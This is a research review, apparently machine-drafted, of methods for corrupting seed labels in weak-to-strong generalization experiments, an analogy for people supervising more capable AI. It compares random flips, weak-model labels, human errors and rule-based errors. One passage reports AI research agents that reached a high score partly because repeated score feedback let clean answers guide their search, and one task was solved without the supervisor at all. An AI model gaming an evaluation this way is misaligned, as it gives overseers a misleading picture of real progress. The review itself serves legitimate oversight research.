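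Much of the success comes from the design, which added wrong labels without removing any correct ones. In most noise experiments the dataset has a fixed size, so each extra wrong label replaces a correct one. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels did more damage than gaining wrong ones, and that a network needed a minimum number of clean labels, which rose with the noise level. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, it needed about 2,000 clean labels when there were 10 random labels for each clean one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

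The averaging argument predicts nearly the same increase. With $\alpha$ random labels per clean one, the correct label leads each incorrect label by a share of $1/(1+\alpha)$, so the total number of labels needed grows as $(1+\alpha)^2$. Only one label in $1+\alpha$ is guaranteed clean, so the number of clean labels needed grows as $1+\alpha$. From $\alpha = 10$ to $\alpha = 50$, this number grows by a factor of 4.6, and the measured factor was 5. In a dataset of 10,000 digits diluted ten to one, only about 900 labels would be guaranteed clean, which is too few.

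*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) helps to reconcile the two findings by following networks through training. Arpit and colleagues replaced between 20% and 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on clean held-out images peaked before the networks had fitted most of the training labels, then fell as they fitted the noise. The networks learned the general patterns first and memorised the exceptions later. Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, slowed memorisation with little harm to learning from real data.

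A student's score under fixed random flips therefore depends on when training stops. The experimenter should not choose the stopping point using the clean held-out answers, but can fix the number of training passes in advance or use a held-out set with the same kind of corruption.

### Language models

Du and colleagues saw the same order of learning in small language models trained from scratch on 40,000 addition problems, 5% of them with random wrong answers. By step 4,000 the model gave the correct sum for nearly all the corrupted problems, although those sums had never appeared in training. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the wrong answers from training. By the end it reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and still solved nearly all the new problems. Results were similar at 2% and 10%, but Du and colleagues expect this harmless kind of memorisation to break down at higher rates.

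Models do not always learn the general pattern before memorising wrong labels. In the arithmetic experiments of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models quickly reached 100% accuracy on their noisy training data, memorising the wrong labels faster than the correct ones, and improved on test problems only much later. Stopping early can help when models learn the pattern first, but here it would have ended training before test accuracy improved.

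Fine-tuning, which means training an already trained language model further on a specific task, is closer to the experiments this report is about. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* covers GPT-2, Qwen2-0.5B and Llama-2-7B. With 20% of the training answers corrupted, the models lost between 0.1 and 7.1 points on sentiment classification, question answering and translation, each scored out of 100. At 40%, Qwen2's sentiment accuracy fell from 94.4% to 57.7%, slightly below the 60% accuracy of its training labels.

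Those figures may overstate the harm from random flips. An appendix compares two ways of choosing which 40% of the labels to flip for GPT-2. The model's accuracy was 82.3% with random selection and 75.5% when examples were selected by their estimated influence on training. The main results also list 75.5% for GPT-2, so they may come from the influence-based selection.

The same paper reports how much the outcome varies between runs. Llama-2 trained on sentiment labels with 40% flipped, using three *seeds* (starting numbers that determine, among other things, the order of the data). Taking 60% as the supervisor's score gives these values of PGR:

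| Seed | Accuracy after clean labels | Accuracy after 40% flips | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 94.5% | 95.7% | 1.03 |
| 22 | 94.5% | 83.5% | 0.68 |
| 7 | 94.0% | 27.2% | −0.96 |

A researcher who ran only one of these could have concluded, depending on which one, that the student fully overcame its supervisor's errors or that training ruined it. The 27.2% score is worse than a coin toss, perhaps because the model stopped producing usable labels. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 scored 1.1%, because any output other than the expected word counted as wrong.

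Random errors below about 10% thus look fairly harmless in controlled tasks, and results at 40% are unstable. The evidence is thin, though. The addition models were tiny, and the largest fine-tuned model, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) describes a dramatic decline in GPT-4o, a much larger model, when 10% of its fine-tuning data was incorrect. But that data contained incorrect content, some of it subtly wrong, and not random flips, so it does not settle how large models respond to random errors. (In reinforcement learning, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports good results with 60% random wrong answers and poor ones with 90%.)

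### What flips are good for

Random flips are most useful as a control for other kinds of error. Suppose a student scores 90% after training on 10,000 clean labels and 80% when a common misconception has made 2,000 of them wrong. The drop could come from having fewer correct labels or from being misled by the wrong ones. To separate these causes, the experimenter can train the student in two separate runs, first on only the 8,000 correctly labeled questions, then on all 10,000 with the misconception's errors corrected and 2,000 labels flipped at random. If the student scores 89% in the first run and 87% in the second, about 1 point of the loss comes from having fewer correct labels, 2 more from random noise and the remaining 7 from the pattern of the misconception.

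This comparison works only if the random flips produce the same number of errors in each class as the misconception. If the misconception changed 1,500 "false" labels to "true" and 500 "true" labels to "false", the random flips should do the same. Otherwise some of the 7 points could come from the shifted threshold.

Flips also test the experiment's code, because the right outcome is known in advance at some error rates. With half of the labels flipped in a two-class task, the labels contain no information, so the student should learn nothing about the task from them. If it scores higher than it did before training, clean answers may have leaked into the training data. A score above 50% alone doesn't show a leak, since a pretrained student may already know the task (Qwen2 scored 70% on sentiment before any fine-tuning). With every label flipped, a student trained from scratch should get about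 as many questions wrong as it would have got right with clean labels.

The third use is a dose series, with runs at perhaps 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% flips and several seeds at each rate. Other errors can then be compared with the resulting curve. For example, a misconception at 20% might lower the score as much as random flips at 38%, which is easier to interpret than a PGR alone. The experimenter should say whether the total number of labels or the number of correct ones stayed constant, since Rolnick and colleagues got their striking results by holding the number of correct ones constant.

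### Why a high score proves little

A student that scores well under random flips has shown that it can remove noise, but not that it can reject a mistaken belief, because random errors don't reflect any belief. Baygorrea and Gomes measured how much their network's predictions depended on the wrong labels after accounting for the correct class. The dependence was strong on the training images but close to zero on new images with freshly drawn errors. The network could memorise individual flips, but the flips followed no rule that it could apply to new images.

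Human errors tend to cluster. Gu and colleagues compared about 50 human labels per image with simulated labels that each had a 10.8% chance of being wrong. People made almost no mistakes on most images and many on a few, whereas the simulated errors occurred at similar rates on all images. Evenly spread errors average out more easily, and *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) reports that labels with real human errors are harder to learn from than labels with synthetic errors at the same noise level.

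The supervisor's score is also misleading under random flips, because a large seed set can make up for a high flip rate and let even a very limited student outperform its supervisor. In Rolnick and colleagues' MNIST experiment, a perceptron, the simplest kind of neural network, reached 40% accuracy even though only about 11% of the labels were correct. Crediting a high PGR to a student's superior ability therefore requires a comparison with a much weaker student trained on the same flipped labels. If the weaker student's PGR is just as high, the result probably owes more to the amount of data than to the stronger student's ability.

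## Labels from weaker models

In 2023, Burns and colleagues proposed training a strong model on a weaker model's labels as an analogy for people supervising a superhuman model. The weaker model's errors come from what it has failed to learn, so they follow patterns that randomly flipped labels lack. The experimenter also doesn't need a theory of how people make mistakes.

### Building the supervisor

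To get weak labels for 10,000 science questions, an experimenter needs about 20,000 questions with correct answers. The experimenter trains a small pretrained model on the first half, then has it answer the second half. Its answers, right and wrong, become the seed data for a larger pretrained model. Burns and colleagues kept related questions, such as several about one passage, in the same half so that the small model would not label near-copies of questions it had trained on.

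An experimenter can set the rate of random flips exactly, but can't choose the small model's error rate. To compare several kinds of error, the experimenter should therefore produce the weak labels first, measure their error rate, and apply the other corruptions at the same rate.

The usual way to make a supervisor weaker is to use a smaller model. The models in the 2023 experiments shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest.

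Training a supervisor on less data also weakens it, but its errors would probably be closer to random than those of a small model trained on plenty of data. The mistakes of a model trained on only 500 questions would depend partly on which 500 it got, so a second model trained on a different 500 would miss partly different questions.

The experimenter can also withhold input features from the supervisor. For SciQ, a set of science questions, Burns and colleagues took the numbers that a mid-sized language model computes for each question and gave supervisors only some of them. Students got all of them, so they could in principle reproduce every answer their supervisors gave. Errors made this way are unusually easy to imitate, and the students barely improved on their supervisors.

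### Soft labels and early stopping

A weak model assigns a probability to each answer, which the experimenter can use as a soft label or round to a hard one. Suppose the weak model gives a true statement a 45% chance of being true. Rounding produces the wrong label, "false", while the soft label of 0.45 is close to neutral and does much less harm to the student model.

Burns and colleagues found that their weak labels were typically well calibrated, meaning that answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time. Soft labels include this confidence, so the student model has information about which answers are less reliable. A person who ticks "true" or "false" doesn't provide that information, so hard labels are closer to ordinary human labelling and probably a harsher test. Soft labels are still common. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also uses them, with GPT-2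 and Qwen-1.8B supervising the much larger Qwen-14B.

(Calibration might also suggest throwing away the labels the supervisor is unsure of. Burns and colleagues tried training on only the most confident 5% to 20% in each class. It helped when about 60% of the weak labels were correct, but stopped being useful at around 70% to 80%.)

The length of training matters because the student learns the supervisor's mistakes as it trains. With unlimited labels and a perfect fit, it would reproduce the supervisor exactly and PGR would be zero. When Burns and colleagues paired a very weak supervisor with a very strong student, the student's accuracy on clean answers often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data. The student had not yet trained on any label twice, so it must have been learning a pattern in the errors rather than memorising individual labels.

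On the language tasks, stopping training when the student's clean score peaked would have raised PGR by about 0.15 compared with training to the end. Stopping when the student agreed most with the weak labels on held-out questions captured only about a third of that improvement, though it needs no clean answers.

### The results from 2023

Burns and colleagues ran the procedure on three kinds of task. The 22 language tasks covered ethics, common sense, sentiment and other subjects, all converted to two-way choices. In the chess task, the model had to find the best first move in a puzzle. In reward modelling, it saw two chatbot responses and predicted which one a human labeller had preferred, as in the training of ChatGPT. (The "clean" answers in that last task are themselves human judgements, so they contain human mistakes.)

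| Task | Labels | Passes through the data | Early stopping | PGR with plain fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 22 language tasks | Soft | 2 | On held-out weak labels | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Hard | 5 | None | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 when the models were close in size |
| Reward modelling | Soft | 1 | None | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

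The students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing, but the three rows differ in more than the task, so they don't clearly show which task is hardest. Training for too long does not explain the poor result on reward modelling, since stopping at the best point would have added only about 0.05. Extra training on the text of the conversations, without the preference labels, added 0.1 to 0.2. Some of those conversations may have contained responses written by people or stronger models, so part of that gain may have come from better examples rather than better use of the labels.

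Burns and colleagues found that, for a given supervisor, larger students recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. Chess results improved when they bridged the size difference in several steps, with each model labelling data for a slightly larger one, but this helped little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests its own method for training chatbots, reports larger gains when supervisor and student were closer in size. A result from one pair of models is therefore weak evidence about other pairs.

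In the chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. PGR doesn't measure this, because its zero point is the supervisor's score and not the student's own starting score. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports the student's starting score along with the three scores used to calculate PGR, for a replication with open-weight models on 15 of the language tasks. On average, the student scored 75.1% before training and 82.5% after, the supervisor scored 79.2%, and the strong ceiling was 86.3%. Those averages give a PGR of 0.46 and show that the student improved on its starting score.

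### The auxiliary confidence loss

The best-known result of the 2023 experiments used a modified training objective. Let $w$ be the supervisor's probability that a statement is true, $s$ the student's probability, and $\hat{s}$ the student's own answer rounded to 0 or 1. With CE for cross-entropy, the loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}(s, w) + \alpha\,\text{CE}(s, \hat{s})$$

The first term rewards the student for agreeing with the supervisor, and the second rewards it for being confident in its own answer. This is the same as training the student on a blended label, $(1-\alpha)w + \alpha\hat{s}$.

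If the supervisor gives a true statement a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8, plain fine-tuning pulls the student towards 0.3, the wrong answer. With $\alpha = 0.75$, the blended label is $0.25 \times 0.3 + 0.75 \times 1 = 0.825$, so the student keeps its correct answer. But if the supervisor gives the statement 0.7 and the student gives it 0.2, the blended label is 0.175 and the student keeps its mistake. Blending works only if the student is usually right when the two disagree.

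Early in training it may not be, so Burns and colleagues raised $\alpha$ from zero to its maximum (0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others) over the first fifth of training. They also chose the rounding threshold so that half of each batch counted as "true". This stops the student from drifting towards giving the same answer every time, but it requires knowing that the two classes are equally common. On an unbalanced task, the experimenter would have to estimate the proportions from the weak labels.

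The confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the most favourable pairing. For smaller students it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning, as the example would suggest, since a student barely better than its supervisor will often be wrong when the two disagree.

### Which errors the student copies

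To the student, a weak model's errors are only partly systematic. A small model that can't combine two facts will keep missing questions that require doing so, but small accidents of training may decide its answers to borderline questions. How much of the pattern the student can learn depends on its own features, as Li and Cai showed for linear learners. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes from theory that errors outside the strong model's main representations do not carry over to it.

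Agreement between student and supervisor gives some idea of how much the student copied. A student that got everything right would agree with an 80%-accurate supervisor on 80% of questions. Burns and colleagues found that agreement after plain fine-tuning was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. A student can repeat most of its supervisor's mistakes and still be more accurate than the supervisor. Suppose that, on two-choice questions, a student agrees with 95% of the 80%-accurate supervisor's correct answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Agreement is $76 + 12 = 88\%$, and the student's accuracy is $76 + 8 = 84\%$.

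The student might have made some of those repeated mistakes even with clean labels. To separate these from mistakes caused by the weak labels, Goel and colleagues compared each student with a copy trained on clean labels. On test questions that the clean-trained copy got right and the supervisor got wrong, the weakly trained student was right 71.9% of the time. The weak labels caused most of the mistakes in the other 28.1%, though some may be due to chance differences between the two training runs.

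The weakly trained student correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that the supervisor got right and the clean-trained copy got wrong. The student had therefore learned some things from the supervisor that clean training missed, so the strong ceiling is not a hard upper limit.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, even though larger students have more capacity to fit whatever labels they get. This held even without early stopping. Overall agreement also fell with student size on chess and reward modelling. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of other, smaller pretrained models, at least from a limited amount of fine-tuning data.

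This result is partly arithmetic, because when there are only two possible answers, a student that is more accurate on the examples the supervisor got wrong must agree with the supervisor less on those examples. It is still informative because training pushed every student towards the wrong labels, and the larger students agreed with them least despite having the most capacity to fit them.

### Why real supervision may be harder

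Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, and both probably make their results too optimistic.

One is *imitation saliency*, the paper's term for the risk that a future model will copy human mistakes more readily than the paper's student models copied a small model's. The agreement results make this more worrying because PGR on language tasks rose with student size while copying fell. If larger models turn out to be better at copying people, PGR could instead fall with student size when the supervisor is human.

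The other difference is *pretraining leakage*. Before the experiment starts, the student has seen people answer similar questions correctly. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that GPT-4's pretraining data contained questions like those in SciQ. The pretraining data also contained chess games, all by players rated at least 1800, a strong amateur level. The weak labels then only have to bring out knowledge the student already has. Nobody has written down the correct answers to questions beyond human ability, so knowledge of that kind may be harder to bring out.

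Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much the student's pretraining matters. They took 154 snapshots of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, two open language models, from successive points in pretraining. They froze each snapshot and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using labels from a weaker model. The classifier predicted which of two chatbot responses was more helpful or more harmless. The earliest students (roughly the first 15 snapshots of Pythia) did not beat their supervisor, but later ones did, with gains that grew and then levelled off.

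So the gain depends on what the student learned in pretraining. But pretraining provides both general features of language and human answers to similar questions, and comparing these snapshots can't separate their effects.

Burns and colleagues ran an image experiment in which the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were two DINO models, which had learned from images without category labels. The researchers trained a linear classifier on each DINO model's features, using AlexNet's labels for 40,000 photographs, and tested it on 10,000 others.

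| DINO student | AlexNet's score | Student's score | Strong ceiling | PGR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 0.578 |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 0.415 |

Both students clearly beat AlexNet, so weak-to-strong gains don't require pretraining on human answers. (The second student gained more points than the first but has a lower PGR because its ceiling is much higher.) The experiment doesn't test imitation saliency, since nothing about DINO's training made it particularly likely to represent AlexNet's mistakes. It also doesn't show how much leakage inflated the language results.

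### When supervisor and student make the same mistakes

A supervisor can't correct a mistake that it shares with the student. To measure such overlap, Goel and colleagues start from *error consistency*, an older measure that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong ($c_{\text{obs}}$) with how often that would happen if their errors were independent ($c_{\text{exp}}$):

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

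Suppose two models each miss 20% of the science questions. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so $c_{\text{exp}} = 0.68$. If they share half of their errors, both are wrong on 10% and both right on 70%, so $c_{\text{obs}} = 0.80$ and $k = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375$. A $k$ of 0 means the errors overlap no more than they would by chance, and a $k$ of 1 means the two models miss exactly the same questions. Goel and colleagues extend the measure to use the models' probabilities and to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

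Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion. Students gained more from training on tasks where their errors overlapped less with the supervisor's, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflects differences in accuracy between the two models. After controlling for those differences, the correlation was −0.35, which corresponds to about 12% of the remaining variation in gains. They note that this correlation does not establish causation.

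In the same paper, Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. They compared each model with others of about the same accuracy, so the trend doesn't show that small models' mistakes are becoming more like those of much larger ones. If weak supervisors and their students are converging too, future weak-to-strong experiments may show smaller gains for reasons unrelated to human supervision.

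Shared errors could also make weak models a harsher stand-in than people. If people and the student miss different questions, human labels will be right more often than weak-model labels where the student is weak. This effect is opposite to that of imitation saliency, and nobody knows which is larger.

### Replications with newer models

Results with newer models have been lower than the headline figure of 0.8. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) used Llama-3.2-1B to supervise Llama-3.1-8B on text classification. Plain fine-tuning gave a PGR of 0.31, and the confidence loss gave only 0.17. When the data distribution shifted, which is closer to asking people about problems outside their experience, the figures fell to 0.11 and 0.005.

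For the first two figures, the supervisor and ceiling are only 1.6 percentage points apart, so the difference between 0.31 and 0.17 is just 0.2 points of accuracy. Another method in the same comparison scored 3.5 points below the supervisor, which gives it a PGR of −2.18. The shifted test has a wider gap of 4 points, so its low figures are more informative.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on judging chatbot responses. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a best PGR of 0.23. Nine AI agents then worked on the problem and, within five days, found a method that scored 0.97.

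That score needs careful interpretation because the agents could submit predictions as often as they liked and received the PGR each time, so the clean answers guided their search. On a mathematics task, agents also found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so they could solve the task without the supervisor.

The leading method carried over to new mathematics and coding data. But when Wen and colleagues tried another of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it gained 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect they did not get a good enough signal from the base model. The method also works by estimating when this particular weak supervisor is likely to be wrong. Human labellers might be wrong on different examples, so a method tuned to one weak model's errors may lose its advantage with people.

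### Do weak models and people miss the same questions?

The evidence on this is indirect. Burns and colleagues had difficulty ratings for their chess puzzles, based on how often people solved them. They warn that puzzles easy for people can be hard for models, and vice versa. On other tasks, they compared human difficulty ratings with rankings by GPT-4 and the confidence of weak models. These measures agreed fairly well on mathematical reasoning but not on some language tasks. For example, GPT-4 tended to rank long questions as harder, although the extra context may make them easier for a small model.

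Matching difficulty wouldn't be enough, because two labellers can find the same questions hard and still get different ones wrong. Error consistency tests more directly whether they get the same ones wrong. Researchers first used it to compare image classifiers with people, and Goel and colleagues cite an early trend in that work toward more human-like mistakes in models trained on more data. It is not yet known whether small language models follow the same trend.

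An experimenter can check whether a weak model's errors resemble people's on the task at hand. Suppose people and a weak model each answer the same 500 science questions and each miss 100 of them. Independent errors would overlap on about 20 questions. An overlap of 50 would give a consistency of 0.375, as in the example above. The experimenter can compare this value with the consistency between two separate groups of people. If the two are close, the weak model's labels are a reasonable substitute for human labels on that task.

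If a weaker model made exactly the same errors as a human supervisor, their true-or-false labels would be identical, and training a student on either set would have the same effect. Imitation saliency would then matter only for future students, which may learn those errors more easily than current ones do.

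## Systematic human-like errors

Nobody yet knows how closely a small model's mistakes match people's, so an experimenter may prefer to imitate mistakes that people actually make. This requires some idea of what human errors look like, and the evidence on that is fairly good for ordinary labelling tasks.

### Where people go wrong

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026), a statistical framework for human labelling, splits a labelling error into three parts. For rater $i$, item $j$ and session $t$,

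$$\epsilon_{ijt} = \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the difficulty of the item. For example, the sentence "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" leaves even a careful reader unsure whether the bird or the cage can talk. The term $\rho_i$ is the rater's stable tendency, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ is noise that varies between sessions.

If many raters share the work, session noise and personal tendencies average out, but errors caused by item difficulty remain. If one person labels everything, that person's tendencies remain too.

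Difficulty varies between and within categories. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), volunteers labelled aerial photographs and made fewer errors on aeroplanes than on any other category except beaches. Within almost every category, they made far more errors on a few pictures than on the rest.

The most useful evidence comes from CIFAR-N, which *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* introduced. It adds three labels from paid online workers to each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, and one to each training image in CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories. Both sets already had official labels, which serve as the clean ground truth.

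The CIFAR-10 workers' errors clustered modestly on the same images. A worker was wrong about 17.7% of the time. If the three workers' errors were independent, all three would be right on 55.8% of the images, and a majority vote would be wrong on at most 8.3%. All three were actually right on 59.8%, and the vote was wrong on 9.0%. On about 240 images, all three workers chose the same label and it differed from the official one, though some of those official labels may be mistaken.

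Workers also tended to confuse categories that look alike. They swapped trucks and automobiles far more often than most other pairs, and they gave about a fifth of the snake and worm images in CIFAR-100 the other animal's label. Even within one category, the errors depended on the image. When the researchers sorted each category's images into five groups of similar pictures, the pattern of wrong labels differed between groups (p ≈ $10^{-36}$).

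To test whether this structure does harm, the researchers made a randomised copy of the workers' errors. They kept the rate at which the workers confused each pair of categories, but chose at random which images within a category got the wrong label. They then trained the same image network on both sets of labels. The PGR columns below use the share of correct training labels as the supervisor's score, and the network's accuracy when trained on clean labels (92.9% for CIFAR-10 and 76.7% for CIFAR-100) as the strong ceiling.

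| Labels | Error rate | Accuracy, human errors | Accuracy, randomised copy | PGR, human errors | PGR, randomised copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, majority of three workers | 9.0% | 87.8% | 92.1% | −1.64 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, one worker | 17.2% | 85.0% | 91.0% | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10, worst of three | 40.2% | 77.7% | 86.7% | 0.54 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100, one worker | 40.2% | 55.5% | 56.7% | −0.25 | −0.18 |

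The second row is the closest to ordinary labelling. A researcher who used the randomised copy would report that the student recovered four fifths of the gap, when with the workers' real errors it recovered about one fifth. (In the first row, supervisor and ceiling are only 2 points apart, so the −1.64 means that the student ended up 3 points below its teachers.)

People made the errors in the third row, but nobody labels data the way this set was built. For each image, the researchers used a wrong label whenever any of the three workers had given one, which they could do only because they had the correct labels.

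How much harder human errors are than randomised ones also depends on the training method and the dataset. The gap almost vanished with DivideMix, which first picks out the labels most likely to be clean and scored 92.6% even on the worst-of-three labels. On CIFAR-100, the gap was small with every method.

Similarly, for text, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that models stayed accurate under high rates of random flips, but that this robustness did not extend to human errors. Human errors correlate with the wording of the text, so a model can learn them as if they were part of the task. They are also harder to find afterwards. A model usually has a high loss on a randomly flipped label, but its losses on human errors overlapped much more with its losses on correct labels. *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023) describes the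 extreme case, where the model and the annotator make the same mistake on an example, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal the error.

### When the judge has seen the model's answer

Image labelling involves little persuasion, but someone who supervises a capable AI system will often read the system's answer first, and that answer may cause the supervisor's error.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants first stated how confident they were in each option. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that such answers were usually but not always right (the true figure was 75%), and stated their confidence again. After about 20 minutes of online research, they stated it a third time. Half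 the participants also received research questions from GPT-4 to help them check its answer.

The list did not help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%. Ten people who worked without any AI also averaged 73%. But after their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose more when it was right. This happened even in a second wave, when participants earned an extra $15 for each correct answer.

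Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Another possible explanation is that online sources are also misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so research would lead people towards the wrong answer whether or not they had seen GPT-4's. Either way, people would make errors on the questions that the AI gets wrong. If the student resembles that AI, supervisor and student will share mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found smaller gains in that situation.

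An earlier experiment in the same paper gives a rough estimate of the effect's size. After 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, their answers were right 71% of the time, compared with 75% for the model's own answers. Their log-odds in favour of the model's answer rose by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. A rise of 0.80 would take an undecided person to 69% confidence in a wrong answer. Participants who first read arguments for both options moved less towards the model's answer and were right more often when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy was no better.

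In *Confirmation Bias*, the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) restrict these null results to the simple procedures they tried. They also reanalyse an older study in which people with an AI assistant did better than either people or the assistant alone, and suggest that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the assistant. An experimenter could simulate a supervisor that does the same. If it knows 40% of the answers and copies the rest from an assistant that gets 75% of those right, its error rate is $0.6 \times 0.25 = 15\%$, and the assistant makes all the same errors.

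### Using labels from real people

The most direct way to get human errors into seed data is to find a task where people have given answers that may be wrong and someone else has the correct ones.

1. Find a dataset with both sets of answers, or collect the human answers for a task that already has clean ones. For text, *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* makes use of disagreements between annotators, for instance by treating non-experts' labels as the noisy ones and experts' labels as correct.
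2. Check a sample of the "errors". In CIFAR-100, workers often labelled a picture of a man holding a flatfish "man" where the official label is "flatfish". Both are in the picture, so training on "man" doesn't show how a student copes with a mistake.
3. Decide whose answers to use. One worker's labels, a majority vote and a worst-of-three set have different error rates and different patterns.

An existing dataset costs nothing, and new labels can be cheap. The CIFAR-10 workers earned three cents for every ten images, so 150,000 labels cost $450 before bonuses. Careful judgements cost far more. Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 per question, and at that rate labels for 10,000 questions would cost $175,000.

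Chess is a promising second source. Online chess sites publish many games with the players' ratings, and a chess engine, a program that plays far better than any person, can find a strong move in every position. The experimenter takes positions from games between weak players, uses the move the player chose as the seed label, and scores the student against the engine. Choosing lower-rated players raises the error rate. Because many positions have several good moves, a move should count as wrong only if the engine rates it clearly worse than the best one.

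Chess could also be used to test imitation saliency, the worry that students may copy human mistakes. Researchers could pretrain one student on games by strong players only, and another on games by players of all levels. If the second student copied more of the weak players' mistakes, that would support the worry.

The main weakness of real human labels is that they exist mostly for tasks that people can do. A worker who mislabels a blurry photo of a truck is careless or can't see the truck properly. Someone reviewing a million lines of code may make different kinds of errors, because they lack the ability to judge the code.

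The error rate is also hard to adjust. If 40% of the human labels are wrong and the experimenter wants 20%, correcting a random half of the errors gives the right overall rate, but it also halves the error rate on each kind of question. A misconception that made 60% of the labels on questions about summer wrong now makes only 30% wrong, so the student can learn the right answer from the correct majority. It is better to correct all the errors on some kinds of question and leave the other kinds alone.

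### Simulating a pool of raters

Gu and colleagues replace human raters with a group of models whose errors, like people's, depend on the example. The method resembles supervision by a single weak model, but a group can also imitate disagreement between raters.

1. Split the data into five parts: clean training and validation sets for the raters, training and validation sets that will receive noisy labels, and a clean test set.
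2. Train about ten rater models on the clean training set. They should differ in architecture, length of training, learning rate and batch size, because a varied pool makes it easier to control the amount of noise.
3. Measure each rater's accuracy on the clean validation set.
4. Have every rater label both noisy sets.
5. Calculate the overall error rate and Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters that equals 1 when they always agree and 0 when they agree no more than chance would produce.
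6. For each example, pick one rater at random and use its label.
7. Train the student on the noisy training set, tune its settings on the noisy validation set, and score it on the clean test set.

Step 6 determines how systematic the errors are. If nine of the ten raters get a question wrong, its label has a 90% chance of being wrong, and similar questions will probably have wrong labels too. If only two raters get it wrong, the chance is 20%, and correct labels on similar questions will usually outweigh the error. Using one rater throughout would make all of that rater's habitual mistakes systematic.

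Gu and colleagues' simulated raters, like people, made most of their errors on a small share of the images. But Gu and colleagues did not try to make the raters fail on the same images as people, so a pool can have a realistic number of hard examples that are not the ones people find hard.

At equal error rates, simulated raters' errors tended to do more damage than random flips on two-class tasks and less on tasks with many classes. A probable reason is that raters facing many classes mostly confuse similar ones, such as two kinds of mammal, so the student still learns the broad distinctions.

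The method needs about half of the clean data for the raters, plus the computation to train ten small models. Hitting a target error rate takes trial and error.

### Writing the mistake as a rule

Corrupting labels by a rule gives the experimenter the most control. The experimenter chooses a cue that people rely on too much, measures it on every example, and changes the labels wherever it leads to the wrong answer, starting where the cue is strongest and stopping at the chosen error rate.

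In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) wrote rules for producing systematic errors on twelve tasks. They replaced whole sets of labels instead of stopping at a target error rate, but their rules give an idea of the range of errors that can be simulated.

| Question | What decides the untruthful answer |
| --- | --- |
| Is this the right answer to the science question? | Whether the answer appears in the accompanying passage |
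| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Whether the second sentence contains a word such as "not" or "never" |
| Is this review positive? | Whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words |
| Is this city the capital of its region? | Whether it is the region's largest city |
| Is this sum correct? | Whether it equals the true sum with the first digit raised by one |

A hurried reader might well make the first four mistakes. Nobody adds the way the fifth rule implies, so its errors are systematic but not human-like.

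For supervision of AI systems, an obvious error to simulate is accepting any answer that sounds confident. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that non-experts can judge an expert's trustworthiness by surface features such as tone, confidence and crispness. It gives no measurements, and it treats these features as possibly useful signals. The error would be trusting them too much, and an experimenter would have to measure how often people do that.

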